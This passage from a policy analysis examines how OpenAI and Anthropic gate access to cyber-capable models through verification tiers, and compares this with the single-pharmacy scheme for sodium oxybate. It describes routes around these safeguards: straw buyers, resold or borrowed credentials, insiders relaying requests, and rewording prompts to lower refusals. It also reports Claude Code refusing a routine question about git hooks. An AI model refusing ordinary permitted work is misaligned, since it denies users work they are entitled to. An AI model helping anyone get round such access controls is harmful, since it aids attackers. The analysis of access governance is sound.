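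Later that month the administration turned to a separate voluntary accord on how companies police themselves, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The text was still unreleased when officials previewed the pact on September 29, and *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted open questions about enforcement. On December 3 the White House published deadlines for the signatories (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of these commitments covers the selection of trusted partners.

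### Whether a government should hold the list

A government can know things about an applicant that a developer cannot. Its intelligence agencies may have learned that a hostile state has broken into the applicant's network or recruited one of its employees, and may be unable to tell Anthropic or OpenAI. The government can also prosecute people who misuse access, whereas a developer can do little more than close the account and sue. The executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases where people use AI to break into computers.

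This is the best argument for a state role, but there is little public evidence for it so far. The one well-documented intervention is said to have begun with a report from Amazon, a private company that sells Anthropic's models. If intelligence agencies have kept a compromised firm off a partner list, they have not said so, and they may have good reason not to. Officials have published no figures on diversion from the lists they influenced, so outsiders cannot compare their record with Anthropic's.

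A government could also reach defenders whom a developer overlooks. The order directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Most of these organisations are too small for Glasswing. A single public list could spare them from lobbying each developer. The 20 or so customers in OpenAI's June preview were a much narrower group, but that preview lasted less than two weeks and is weak evidence of what a permanent programme would do.

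The argument that the government is more accountable than Anthropic is weakened when voters and legislators don't know what officials chose. Voters can remove a president, though not Anthropic's chief executive, and Congress can question officials, but both need to know about the choices first. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill on AI oversight, complained in June of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out" without a law or a process. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it drafts its own rules. Gizmodo also reported in June that the White House had curbed the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which tells the public about models' capabilities.

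Secrecy has some justification. Publishing the exact tests would help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and naming every partner would give attackers a list of targets. Neither reason applies to general entry criteria, such as what a hospital or security firm must prove to get access. Keeping these criteria secret mainly helps companies that already talk to officials. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

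A firm that fails to get on the list has no obvious way to appeal. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Executive orders routinely include this limit, and it does not block lawsuits under other laws. But a rejected firm would have trouble finding a decision to challenge, because officials say the developer decides, and the developer can reply that it was following the government's wishes. American drug law requires the FDA to weigh patients' access when it restricts a medicine, but the order sets no comparable test for leaving someone off the partner list.

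These gaps leave room for favouritism because officials have so much discretion in private. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other party, though no source documents a political choice of partners. The group also cites the administration's long dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to label a supply-chain risk. But the administration also delayed OpenAI's model, which is hard to explain as hostility to Anthropic, and the group accepts that another administration might have taken similar action over Mythos.

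The harm to people in allied countries is easier to document. The June directive sorted users by nationality, so it shut out a British hospital's security team along with hostile intelligence services. Nationality is quick to check but a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. The institute later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so this did not become a lasting ban. Even a delay can do harm, though, because foreign testers help find the jailbreaks that worried officials in June. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as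 models become more sophisticated.

Many critics object less to government involvement than to how this administration has handled it. Anthropic said on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more sceptical of state control and described the private framework to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime".

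The government could take a narrower role and still do most of what it does well. Officials could publish minimum criteria, warn developers about particular applicants based on secret intelligence, and let an independent reviewer with security clearance hear appeals. Developers would still check applicants and be accountable for ordinary refusals. This would limit secrecy to the cases that need it, but it would not help a firm that was wrongly suspected and could not be told why.

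## OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: access by application

Security teams that neither Anthropic nor the government had picked could still apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for fewer restrictions. OpenAI announced its programme on February 5, two months before Project Glasswing, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme offered an identity check to people whose security work might trigger OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in April.

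### From Trusted Access to Blue and Red

Like Wybitul, OpenAI argued for checking users because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for cybersecurity work in February, came with automatic monitors for suspicious activity, which OpenAI expected to interfere with some honest developers' work. Users who verified their identity would be blocked less often. Teams that wanted still more permissive models could only express interest in a separate, invite-only programme, so OpenAI was selecting some users individually from the start.

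In April OpenAI added further tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less often and to analyse finished programs without their source code. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Two days later OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners of Glasswing. Some of the same firms were therefore early participants in both programmes, though the list doesn't prove that OpenAI turned smaller firms away, since any company would rather advertise famous customers.

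OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated the levels of access in May with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered safer help. Under Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, built the tool for the live attack. The published request named a target but did not indicate that the user had permission to test it. At that level, OpenAI has to rely mostly on checks on the user to prevent misuse, where it relies on refusals for everyone else.

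On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers under their current names. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as analysing malware or confirming that a flaw is real. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including exploit development. OpenAI first offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, although a few individuals may have access as an exception.

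### An individual's application

An applicant for Blue must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid ChatGPT plan. The applicant must then turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys, which are cryptographic credentials that a fake login page cannot capture. This requires registering two sign-in methods, including at least one physical security key, a small device that connects to a computer or phone. OpenAI then signs the account out everywhere and disables passwords and codes sent by email or text. The applicant must also store recovery keys, because anyone who loses these and every sign-in method may lose the account permanently.

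The identity check can begin only after that. Persona, a verification company, handles the government identity document, and Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. After passing, the applicant selects the physical key to use for Daybreak and checks for a decision.

Finishing every step does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also weighs the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The latter criterion has little to do with identity and is hard to reconcile with the company's April promise of clear, objective criteria. A researcher with published discoveries can meet it easily, but the only technician at a small firm may need the model just as much and have no such work to cite.

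OpenAI requires a key with current certification under FIDO2, the technical standard for these devices, and a credential that cannot be copied off the key. It does not accept a passkey on a phone or in a password manager, and it currently rejects two products by name, the TrustKey T110 and T120. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT’s new Advanced Account Security features* gives £61 as the price of a discounted bundle of two keys, though one key is enough. That is a small sum for a professional, but it is many times the $2 or less that Wybitul estimated for an identity check, and users must also pay for the subscription. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing individual users to add a key from September 1 to October 1.

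The identity check ties a real person to the account when they apply, and the key protects the account at each later login. US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs combine the same two controls. A key makes it much harder for a thief to take over a verified account remotely, but it does little to stop a straw buyer, who can hand over the key with the account or type in someone else's requests.

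### Organisations and their promises

Organisations apply within OpenAI's products. Any employee can start the form, but an administrator has to submit it. The organisation describes its security work and how it will use the models, and OpenAI then checks the applicant's identity document and basic facts about the business. Under the May rules, an organisation could avoid the physical-key rules for individuals by attesting that its own login system resists phishing.

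The customer also accepts the participant terms that OpenAI published with the application form. It guarantees that its answers are true and promises to report any material change. Only its own staff with a valid need may use the access. It may not share its credentials with outsiders, or sell them the capability, without OpenAI's written consent, and it must report suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer covers OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this clause are exempt from it.

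A criminal front company would readily sign all of this. The terms matter more to a real company, which now has money at stake if an employee lends out an account. They also conflict, because the customer must report misuse but may face unlimited liability once it does. A security manager who finds a small leak therefore has a reason to fix it without reporting it, as a hospital or a whitelisted partner does.

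After OpenAI approves an organisation, reduced refusals stay off until its owner or administrator turns them on for particular people or projects. OpenAI therefore relies on the customer to decide who inside the company should have the capability, as Anthropic did with its Glasswing partners.

### What Blue and Red unlock

To compare the tiers, OpenAI built a test that measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, getting past a login, or turning a limited account into one with full control.

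| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Blue is therefore almost useless for this kind of work. OpenAI explains that Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses because of its training. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. The 2.0% figure is little evidence of how useful Blue is to a malware analyst, because the test covers only the riskier tasks that OpenAI reserves for Red. OpenAI also did not publish the full set of requests, so outsiders cannot judge how many of them a typical penetration tester would make.

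Red's main advantage is that its model refuses fewer requests, and its advantage in skill is less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym. On OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, which is harder, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best under the standard limit on the number of turns. OpenAI does not explain how a model that refuses 98% of advanced requests can still lead a test of exploit writing, but one likely reason is that refusals depend on how a task is worded and presented. If so, a patient malicious Blue user could get more out of the model than its 2.0% compliance rate suggests.

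Newer models have made Blue less useful to individuals. OpenAI's current rules, simplified here, set the safeguards model by model.

| Model | Ordinary account | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
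| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

An independent researcher who has bought the key and passed the identity check gets the same GPT-6.2 Astra as everyone else. OpenAI's caution is understandable, because this model broke through the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network. But for a more capable model, the company has stopped relying on personal identity and asks for an approved organisation instead.

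To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation that OpenAI has already approved must be approved again for that model and have its security set-up verified. Requests made through the API, the channel that customers' own software uses, must come from internet addresses on an allowlist. Someone with a stolen credential would therefore have to send requests through the customer's own network, which is harder than logging in from abroad and easier for the customer to notice. The allowlist does not prevent misuse by employees already on that network.

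### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's public models block more security work than its customers would like. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The tool refused, citing its restrictions on cyber content. The Cyber Verification Program, which started that month with Claude Opus 4.7, gave vetted teams a single level of relief from such blocks on the Opus and Sonnet models. Mythos remained available only to Glasswing's partners.

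On October 6, Anthropic replaced both arrangements with three tiers, each of which includes Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic based that total on a survey of a limited number of partners. The table gives the current terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

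| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
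| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For Defense Access, an individual must show government photo ID, describe the security work and accept the terms, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its registration details and attest to certain security controls. It must also use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys at least every seven days. These keys let programs use the account, and staff often leak them by accident, for example by publishing them with their code. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for this tier and require logins that resist phishing.

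Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. They must then prove their line of work. An established testing firm can do this with one item from a list that includes a recognised accreditation and a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and produce a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. In-house teams submit evidence of their company's security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

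These requirements come much closer to testing an applicant's purpose than a passport check does, and a fake company would need at least a year and some convincing paperwork to meet the small-firm version. The public credit looks like the weakest item, because AI models have made flaws much easier to find and one credit is now weaker evidence of a firm's experience than it was a few years ago. But the strict items also mean that experienced testers who leave a large firm to start their own may have to wait out the year, and that freelancers cannot apply for Red Team Access at all.

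A testing firm that passes the tier's checks still needs separate approval for each service it offers clients, and client work is most of what such firms do. Anthropic aims to give this approval in about a week. If it meets its targets, a firm waits about three weeks in total before it can do paid work with the model, and longer while the Red Team queue lasts. In an approved service, the firm's staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

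All three tiers change only the cyber safeguards. A verified penetration tester who asks about human viruses faces the same biology restrictions as any other user. This is sensible, because skill at breaking into networks is not evidence of a legitimate need for restricted biological information.

The two companies have nearly reversed their positions on access for individuals since April. At that time, OpenAI promised access for thousands of people, while Anthropic limited Mythos to organisations it had chosen. Now an individual on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, with extra usage credits, while OpenAI's Blue tier leaves OpenAI's newest models unchanged. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's users can do more, because the two companies' standard safeguards block different things and nobody has published a test of both on the same requests.

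### The lists that remain at the top

Specialized Access is open to applications, but it works much like a whitelist. Anthropic and the US government review every organisation together. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems of this kind and explain what work Red Team Access doesn't let them do. The members of Glasswing, the earlier partner list, became the tier's first members and need no new approval for current models.

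In the October version of its rules, Anthropic says it considers an applicant's main business, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and the legal environment where the applicant operates. It also considers whether the capability could be diverted and whether someone, such as a government, could force the applicant to give up access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest applicant can do little to change these circumstances.

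OpenAI now has a similar arrangement, though it developed differently. Its invite-only programme of February became a preview for critical infrastructure in May, and GPT-6 Cyber now requires approval in addition to Red. OpenAI's help pages describe the security set-up for that model but not how the company chooses the organisations, so a firm can be accepted for Red without learning what it would need to get access to GPT-6 Cyber.

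Some selection at this level is reasonable, since a more capable model attracts more malicious applicants. Few organisations have a legitimate reason to attack a grid, even as a test, so a short list wrongly excludes fewer people here than it would for malware analysis. Anthropic's new system also improves on Glasswing because Anthropic publishes criteria and gives qualified applicants a lower tier while it considers their requests for a higher one. Outsiders still cannot tell whether Anthropic or the government was responsible for a refusal.

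### Errors, refusals and excluded places

Before the original September 1 deadline for physical keys, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected. OpenAI said the error was its own, apologised, and told those users to apply again under current requirements, with no guarantee of success. It has not said what went wrong. Removing access suggests that the fault had let people in without a proper check, which would make it a security failure, but the fault could also have damaged the records of people who had passed.

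Some users lost access and could not regain it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person reports a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their "account is ineligible". Another describes exchanging more than 20 messages with an AI support system and repeatedly trying to verify. A user in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* received a welcome email, used Blue for a day and then lost it without explanation, though it is unclear whether the same technical issue was responsible. These threads show how the process fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people whose applications go smoothly rarely post about them.

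Individual applicants must turn on Advanced Account Security, but the setting is not available on accounts that a large employer manages. A user in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* had held access since April through a work email address that could not use the setting. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account. The user opened one, passed Persona's identity check and then got the same message about failed verification or ineligibility. An employer could solve this by applying as an organisation, but an employee who does security work cannot make a company with no interest in Daybreak apply.

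OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping fraud checks secret is useful because a forger who learns which detail gave a document away will correct it. But it also means that people refused for a trivial reason, such as a blurred photograph, cannot tell whether they are permanently barred. OpenAI could at least say whether the problem was the document, the applicant's region or its judgement of their work, which would help forgers very little. Anthropic publishes general grounds for refusal but does not promise to tell applicants which one applied.

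Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, so an honest firm that sent the wrong certificate can correct its mistake. Reapplying helps attackers less than in the worked example, where each attempt was independent, because Anthropic can compare a new application with the old one. An attacker gets an independent attempt mainly by applying under another identity.

An applicant's location can also rule out access, whatever their record. OpenAI cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* that the company was also restricting access for higher-risk entities and jurisdictions. Regional limits may reduce the number of hostile applicants, and some countries' identity documents may be harder to check. But the limits also mean that a hospital in an excluded country has only the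 standard model to defend against AI-assisted attacks, while a determined attacker can look for someone in another country to get access for them.

Cost is an easier barrier to remove. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for services such as water, electricity and local government, in the United States and abroad. The training may matter most to small utilities, which often have nobody to apply for access or act on what the model finds.

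### Resold and fraudulent accounts

The National Cyber Security Centre's warning about illegal resellers, reported in November, concerned access to AI models in general and does not show that Daybreak or Cyber Verification Program accounts are on sale. Resellers can profit from ordinary accounts, which require none of the checks described here, especially if customers know how to get round the safeguards. Verified accounts would sell for more because buyers would have fewer safeguards to get round.

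Both companies ban unapproved resale, but the technical limits probably prevent more of it than the ban does. Suppose a dishonest employee at an approved testing firm wants to sell access to Mythos. Anthropic caps the firm at 75 Red Team users, all of whom must belong to the team named in its application. Adding the buyer would take up a seat, and the firm's administrator could notice. The employee's best option is to run the buyer's requests personally from a company device. Only monitoring can catch that, but an exploit written for a paying criminal may look just like one written for a client.

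A fraudster who wants many individual Blue accounts needs a separate paid plan, registered key and successful identity check for each one. This makes bulk fraud slower and more expensive than opening ordinary accounts, but a seller of stolen identities could still supply the documents. Fraud through an organisation is harder to set up but can yield more access, since one false company could bring in a whole team. To reduce this risk, Anthropic requires evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. The April leak through Anthropic's vendor bypassed all these checks because the group borrowed credentials that already worked.

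Neither company says in its announcements or help pages how many people and organisations it has admitted, refused or later removed. The closest figure is OpenAI's goal in April of reaching thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Even a rough total of removals for misuse would help outsiders judge the access controls, if the company also gave the number of users and described how closely it monitors them. OpenAI should have at least one of these numbers, since it emailed the Blue users who had to verify again.

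## Sodium oxybate: one pharmacy for a drug of abuse

Jazz Pharmaceuticals, which makes the narcolepsy medicine sodium oxybate under the brand name Xyrem, has published counts of users and missing bottles. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparable user counts. From its launch in 2002, Xyrem was available to US patients from only one pharmacy. Jazz recorded very little diversion, but the single pharmacy also helped it delay competitors for years.

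### Why one pharmacy

Narcolepsy makes people sleepy throughout the day. Many patients also have cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control that strong emotions usually trigger. *A Comprehensive Review of Current and Emerging Treatments for Narcolepsy Type 1* describes sodium oxybate as the only drug that improves daytime sleepiness, cataplexy and disturbed sleep at night, so a patient who cannot get it has no full substitute.

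Sodium oxybate is the sodium salt of gamma-hydroxybutyrate (GHB), a street drug. Shops legally sold GHB as a food supplement in the 1980s, according to *Illicit gamma-Hydroxybutyrate (GHB) and Pharmaceutical Sodium Oxybate (Xyrem®)* (Carter, Pardi and colleagues, 2009). Reports then emerged that people were taking it in clubs and using it to sedate victims of sexual assault. It is easy to take too much, because doubling the dose from 4.5 to 9 grams raises its blood level 3.7 times. In 2000 the US government put GHB in Schedule I, the strictest legal category for drugs, but allowed an approved medicine made from it into Schedule III, which doctors can prescribe.

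An ordinary controlled medicine passes through wholesalers and many local pharmacies, and someone can steal it at any of them. Orphan Medical, which developed Xyrem and is now part of Jazz, proposed to remove most of those opportunities by using one central pharmacy. The FDA accepted the plan in 2002 as a good way to enforce the restrictions it wanted, according to an agency memo by Sharp (2017), *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS*. The plan combined identity verification with a whitelist. Any qualified doctor could enrol and then enrol patients, but only one pharmacy was approved to dispense the drug.

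### One prescription, step by step

A doctor who wants to prescribe Xyrem first reads the safety materials and signs an enrolment form. The doctor and patient then fill in and sign a second form, on which the doctor confirms having explained the risks. The doctor sends the prescription to the central pharmacy because no local pharmacy stocks the drug.

Pharmacy staff look up the doctor in a central database and check the doctor's name, state licence and DEA registration number. They also confirm that the patient is enrolled and has no other active prescription for the drug. Before the first shipment, a pharmacist counsels the patient and asks about other medicines, because sedatives and alcohol make sodium oxybate more dangerous. The first shipment contains at most one month's supply, and later shipments contain up to three months' supply.

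The pharmacy confirms the address and tracks the parcel, and the patient or another adult the patient has named must sign for it. The courier returns the parcel after three failed delivery attempts. If a patient asks for an early refill, or says that a bottle was lost, stolen or spilled, the pharmacist must file a risk management report. For an early refill or any suspicion of abuse, the pharmacist also tells the doctor and reads the patient's earlier reports, which can reveal repeated spills that are more suspicious than a single one.

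The database works well against "doctor shopping", in which a patient gets the same drug from several doctors. *The Xyrem® (Sodium Oxybate) Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Program* (Strunc, Black and colleagues, 2021) analysed its records from December 2016 to December 2017. More than 2,000 patients had more than one prescriber in that period, but none had overlapping prescriptions, and no one received shipments under two names.

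### Five diversions in 600,000 bottles

Wang and colleagues (2009) published the early diversion figures, which Carter and colleagues repeat. By March 2008, about 26,000 patients worldwide had received about 600,000 bottles. There were five recorded incidents of diversion, in which someone other than the patient used the drug or meant to. That is about one incident per 120,000 bottles, or one per 5,200 patients.

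The five incidents exclude six thefts after which nobody knew what happened to the drug, and nine in which a thief took it along with other property, such as a backpack. Adding these 15 thefts gives one incident per 30,000 bottles, still low but four times the published rate. The bottle count also covers more than the American pharmacy, because it includes Europe and Canada, where other companies sold the drug.

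The table compares these figures with the later ones from Strunc and colleagues.

| | 2002 to March 2008, worldwide | December 2016 to December 2017, US |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the drug | About 26,000 | 17,037 |
| Bottles | About 600,000 | 375,173 |
| Diversion | 5 recorded incidents | 22 suspected cases, including thefts patients reported |
| Thefts counted separately | 15 | None |
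| Losses | 22 incidents, some of them by patients | 26 bottles, lost in delivery |

The later figures work out to one suspected case per 17,000 bottles. This does not show that diversion rose, because the 2017 count includes unconfirmed suspicions.

Pharmacists filed 3,945 risk reports that year, and most had little to do with diversion. Early refill requests accounted for 1,155 of them, and suicidal thoughts or attempts for another 724. Doctors or pharmacists approved 84% of the early refill requests and refused 49. In 15 of the 22 cases of suspected diversion, the doctor approved the next shipment. These approvals may have been justified, since a patient whose medicine was stolen still needs it. The pharmacy removed no patients for noncompliance during the year, and only five in the programme's first 28 months. The programme therefore worked mainly by preventing duplicate supplies and keeping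 doctors informed.

### Who counted, and what they could not see

People with ties to Jazz produced all of these figures. Wang worked for the company and owned its stock. Carter and Pardi had worked there and still owned stock. Of their two co-authors, one was a paid consultant to Jazz and the other had received grants or consulting fees from many drug companies, including Jazz. A grant from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse supported part of their work. Jazz funded the study by Strunc and colleagues and paid for help with writing it. Four of its seven authors worked for Jazz, a fifth used to, and the other two had received money from the company.

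The counts could still be accurate despite these ties, since a courier's tracking records are fairly hard evidence that a parcel arrived, and Jazz has to submit regular assessments of the programme to the FDA. The larger problem is that once the drug has been delivered, the pharmacy learns about diversion mainly when someone reports it. A patient who takes two-thirds of the prescribed dose, sells the rest and never asks for an early refill looks the same to the pharmacy as a compliant one. Pharmacists filed 451 reports in 2017 about patients who had more of the drug than they needed. Nothing suggests that these patients sold it, but leftover medicine can be sold, and the count leaves out patients who hide theirs.

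The pharmacy also did not promptly pass some side-effect reports on to Jazz. In a warning letter, the FDA (2011) told Jazz that it had failed to submit 74 reports of serious, unexpected side effects on time between 2003 and 2010. At least ten involved deaths, according to Fierce Pharma's *Jazz didn't notify FDA of 74 serious side-effect reports*, though a report does not establish that the drug was the cause. Jazz said it had not known about the reports until April 2011 because they had gone to the pharmacy. It admitted that it had previously had no procedure for checking whether the pharmacy passed such reports on.

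The letter concerned side effects, so it does not prove that diversions went unreported. But much of the period overlaps with the one Wang and colleagues covered. If Jazz did not have these reports, their figures on deaths and abuse may be incomplete. The FDA rejected the company's excuse and held it responsible for what its contractor knew. An AI developer that relies on contractors and cloud platforms to notice misuse could be equally uninformed, as Anthropic seems to have been for two weeks in April 2026.

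A low count is also weaker evidence that the single pharmacy works if few people want to get round it. GHB users had other sources, including chemicals that the body converts into GHB and, for a time, home chemistry kits sold online. Carter and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of 51 American users of illicit GHB. Only a handful, all of whom worked in healthcare, had heard of Xyrem, and none had tried to get a prescription. Demand was falling too. American poison centres recorded 1,916 exposures to GHB and related chemicals in 2001 and 518 in 2007. The single pharmacy may have prevented a good deal of diversion, but it was never tested by buyers who had no other source.

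### What the gate cost patients

Jazz itself argued against the single pharmacy in 2009, telling the FDA that the arrangement "imposes numerous impediments to patient access" and might deprive patients of an important medicine. *A Practical Guide to the Therapy of Narcolepsy and Hypersomnia Syndromes* also lists the difficulty of prescribing sodium oxybate as one reason its use was limited. Patients interviewed for *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2022) complained about late deliveries and having to be at home to sign for them, though some preferred home delivery to dealing with a local pharmacy.

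The clearest sign of wrongful exclusion comes from the programme's own records, which show that 1,198 patients lost their enrolment in 2017 because their doctor had left the programme, usually by moving, retiring or asking to leave. That is equal to about 7% of the patients who received the drug that year. They could enrol again through another certified doctor, but finding one may have been difficult, since only 4,524 doctors in the country had prescribed the drug that year. Strunc and colleagues do not report how many of these patients went without treatment or for how long.

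Enrolment also did not guarantee that doctors understood the drug. In a survey of 121 prescribers who had gone through certification, 24% wrongly thought the FDA had approved it for insomnia, and 22% did not identify coma and death as risks. Only 2% of the doctors invited took part, so these percentages are rough.

### How a safety programme held off competitors

Jazz made its complaint about access in a proposal to let several certified pharmacies dispense Xyrem. Later in 2009, the company applied to sell the drug for fibromyalgia, a much more common condition, and again proposed multiple pharmacies. The FDA rejected the fibromyalgia application in October 2010 for unrelated reasons. By then, the generic drug maker Roxane had applied to sell a copy of Xyrem.

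In early 2011 Jazz abruptly dropped its proposal for more pharmacies. By then it had listed several patents on the distribution programme with the FDA. Drug patents normally cover the substance or its use, but these covered the safety system that the FDA required. A competitor that copied the system closely risked infringing the patents, while one that designed a different system had to persuade the FDA that it was equally safe.

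The FDA came to think that any pharmacy able to meet the certification requirements could dispense the drug safely. In December 2013 it told Jazz to remove the one-pharmacy limit. Jazz appealed, arguing that the change would put patients and others at risk and that the agency had no power to order it. But at a meeting in August 2014, a Jazz representative accepted that two or more specialist pharmacies might be able to prevent diversion. The FDA still approved the single pharmacy in February 2015, because the dispute took up staff time and the legal question affected few other drugs. It said it still worried about the burden on patients, and that no other REMS limited a drug to one pharmacy.

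American law also required generic makers to share a single REMS with the brand-name company unless the FDA waived the rule, so they had to negotiate with Jazz, whose sales they hoped to take. Jazz at first wanted decisions made by consensus, which would have given it a veto, while the generic companies wanted one vote each, which would have let them outvote Jazz. Each side accused the other of stalling, and the FDA had no effective way to make them agree.

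Sharp does not decide who was to blame, but argues that Jazz's reversal and its statements to investors suggest it knew the programme could block or delay generics. In a 2013 filing, Jazz had warned that changes to the programme might weaken its patents' protection against generic competitors. The memo gives one party's view of the dispute, and Jazz did have a real safety argument, since one pharmacy with one database is simpler to supervise than several. But safety concerns do not easily explain why Jazz proposed more pharmacies in 2009 and called the idea dangerous in 2014, although the drug had not changed.

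Jazz had unusual control over this programme. It maintained the database, the pharmacy consulted Jazz before removing a doctor, and their contract gave Jazz exclusive ownership of side-effect reports. Jazz could therefore use the programme's good record to argue against change, while competitors had no comparable data. An AI company that runs the only system for granting access to a capability would have a similar advantage over its rivals and its regulator.

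### After the single pharmacy

On January 17, 2017, more than six years after Roxane applied, the FDA approved the first generic and waived the shared-programme rule. The generic companies could use several certified mail-order pharmacies. FDA's *Xyrem (sodium oxybate) Information* describes the "switch system" that connects them. When a prescription arrives, the pharmacy sends a query through the switch, which checks separate databases for the patient, the doctor and any overlapping prescription. The pharmacy must then ask the Xyrem programme whether the patient has an active prescription there, and whether it has removed the patient or doctor for suspected abuse or diversion. If every check is clear, the pharmacy ships the drug and reports the prescription to the Xyrem programme.

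This reproduces the protection against duplicate prescriptions, but the programmes do not have to exchange individual risk reports. The FDA reasoned that most reports are harmless and that serious ones would lead to the patient's removal. The Xyrem pharmacy removed no patients for noncompliance in 2017, which casts some doubt on that reasoning. A patient with several suspicious refill requests could move to the generic programme, and its pharmacists would not see that history unless the doctor mentioned it.

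Competition has since grown to include Lumryz, Avadel's version of the drug. FDA's *LUMRYZ (sodium oxybate extended-release) REMS Program* (2023) also allows multiple pharmacies to dispense it. The pharmacies must contact the other oxybate programmes before dispensing, and Avadel must audit each pharmacy within 90 days of its first order and every year after that.

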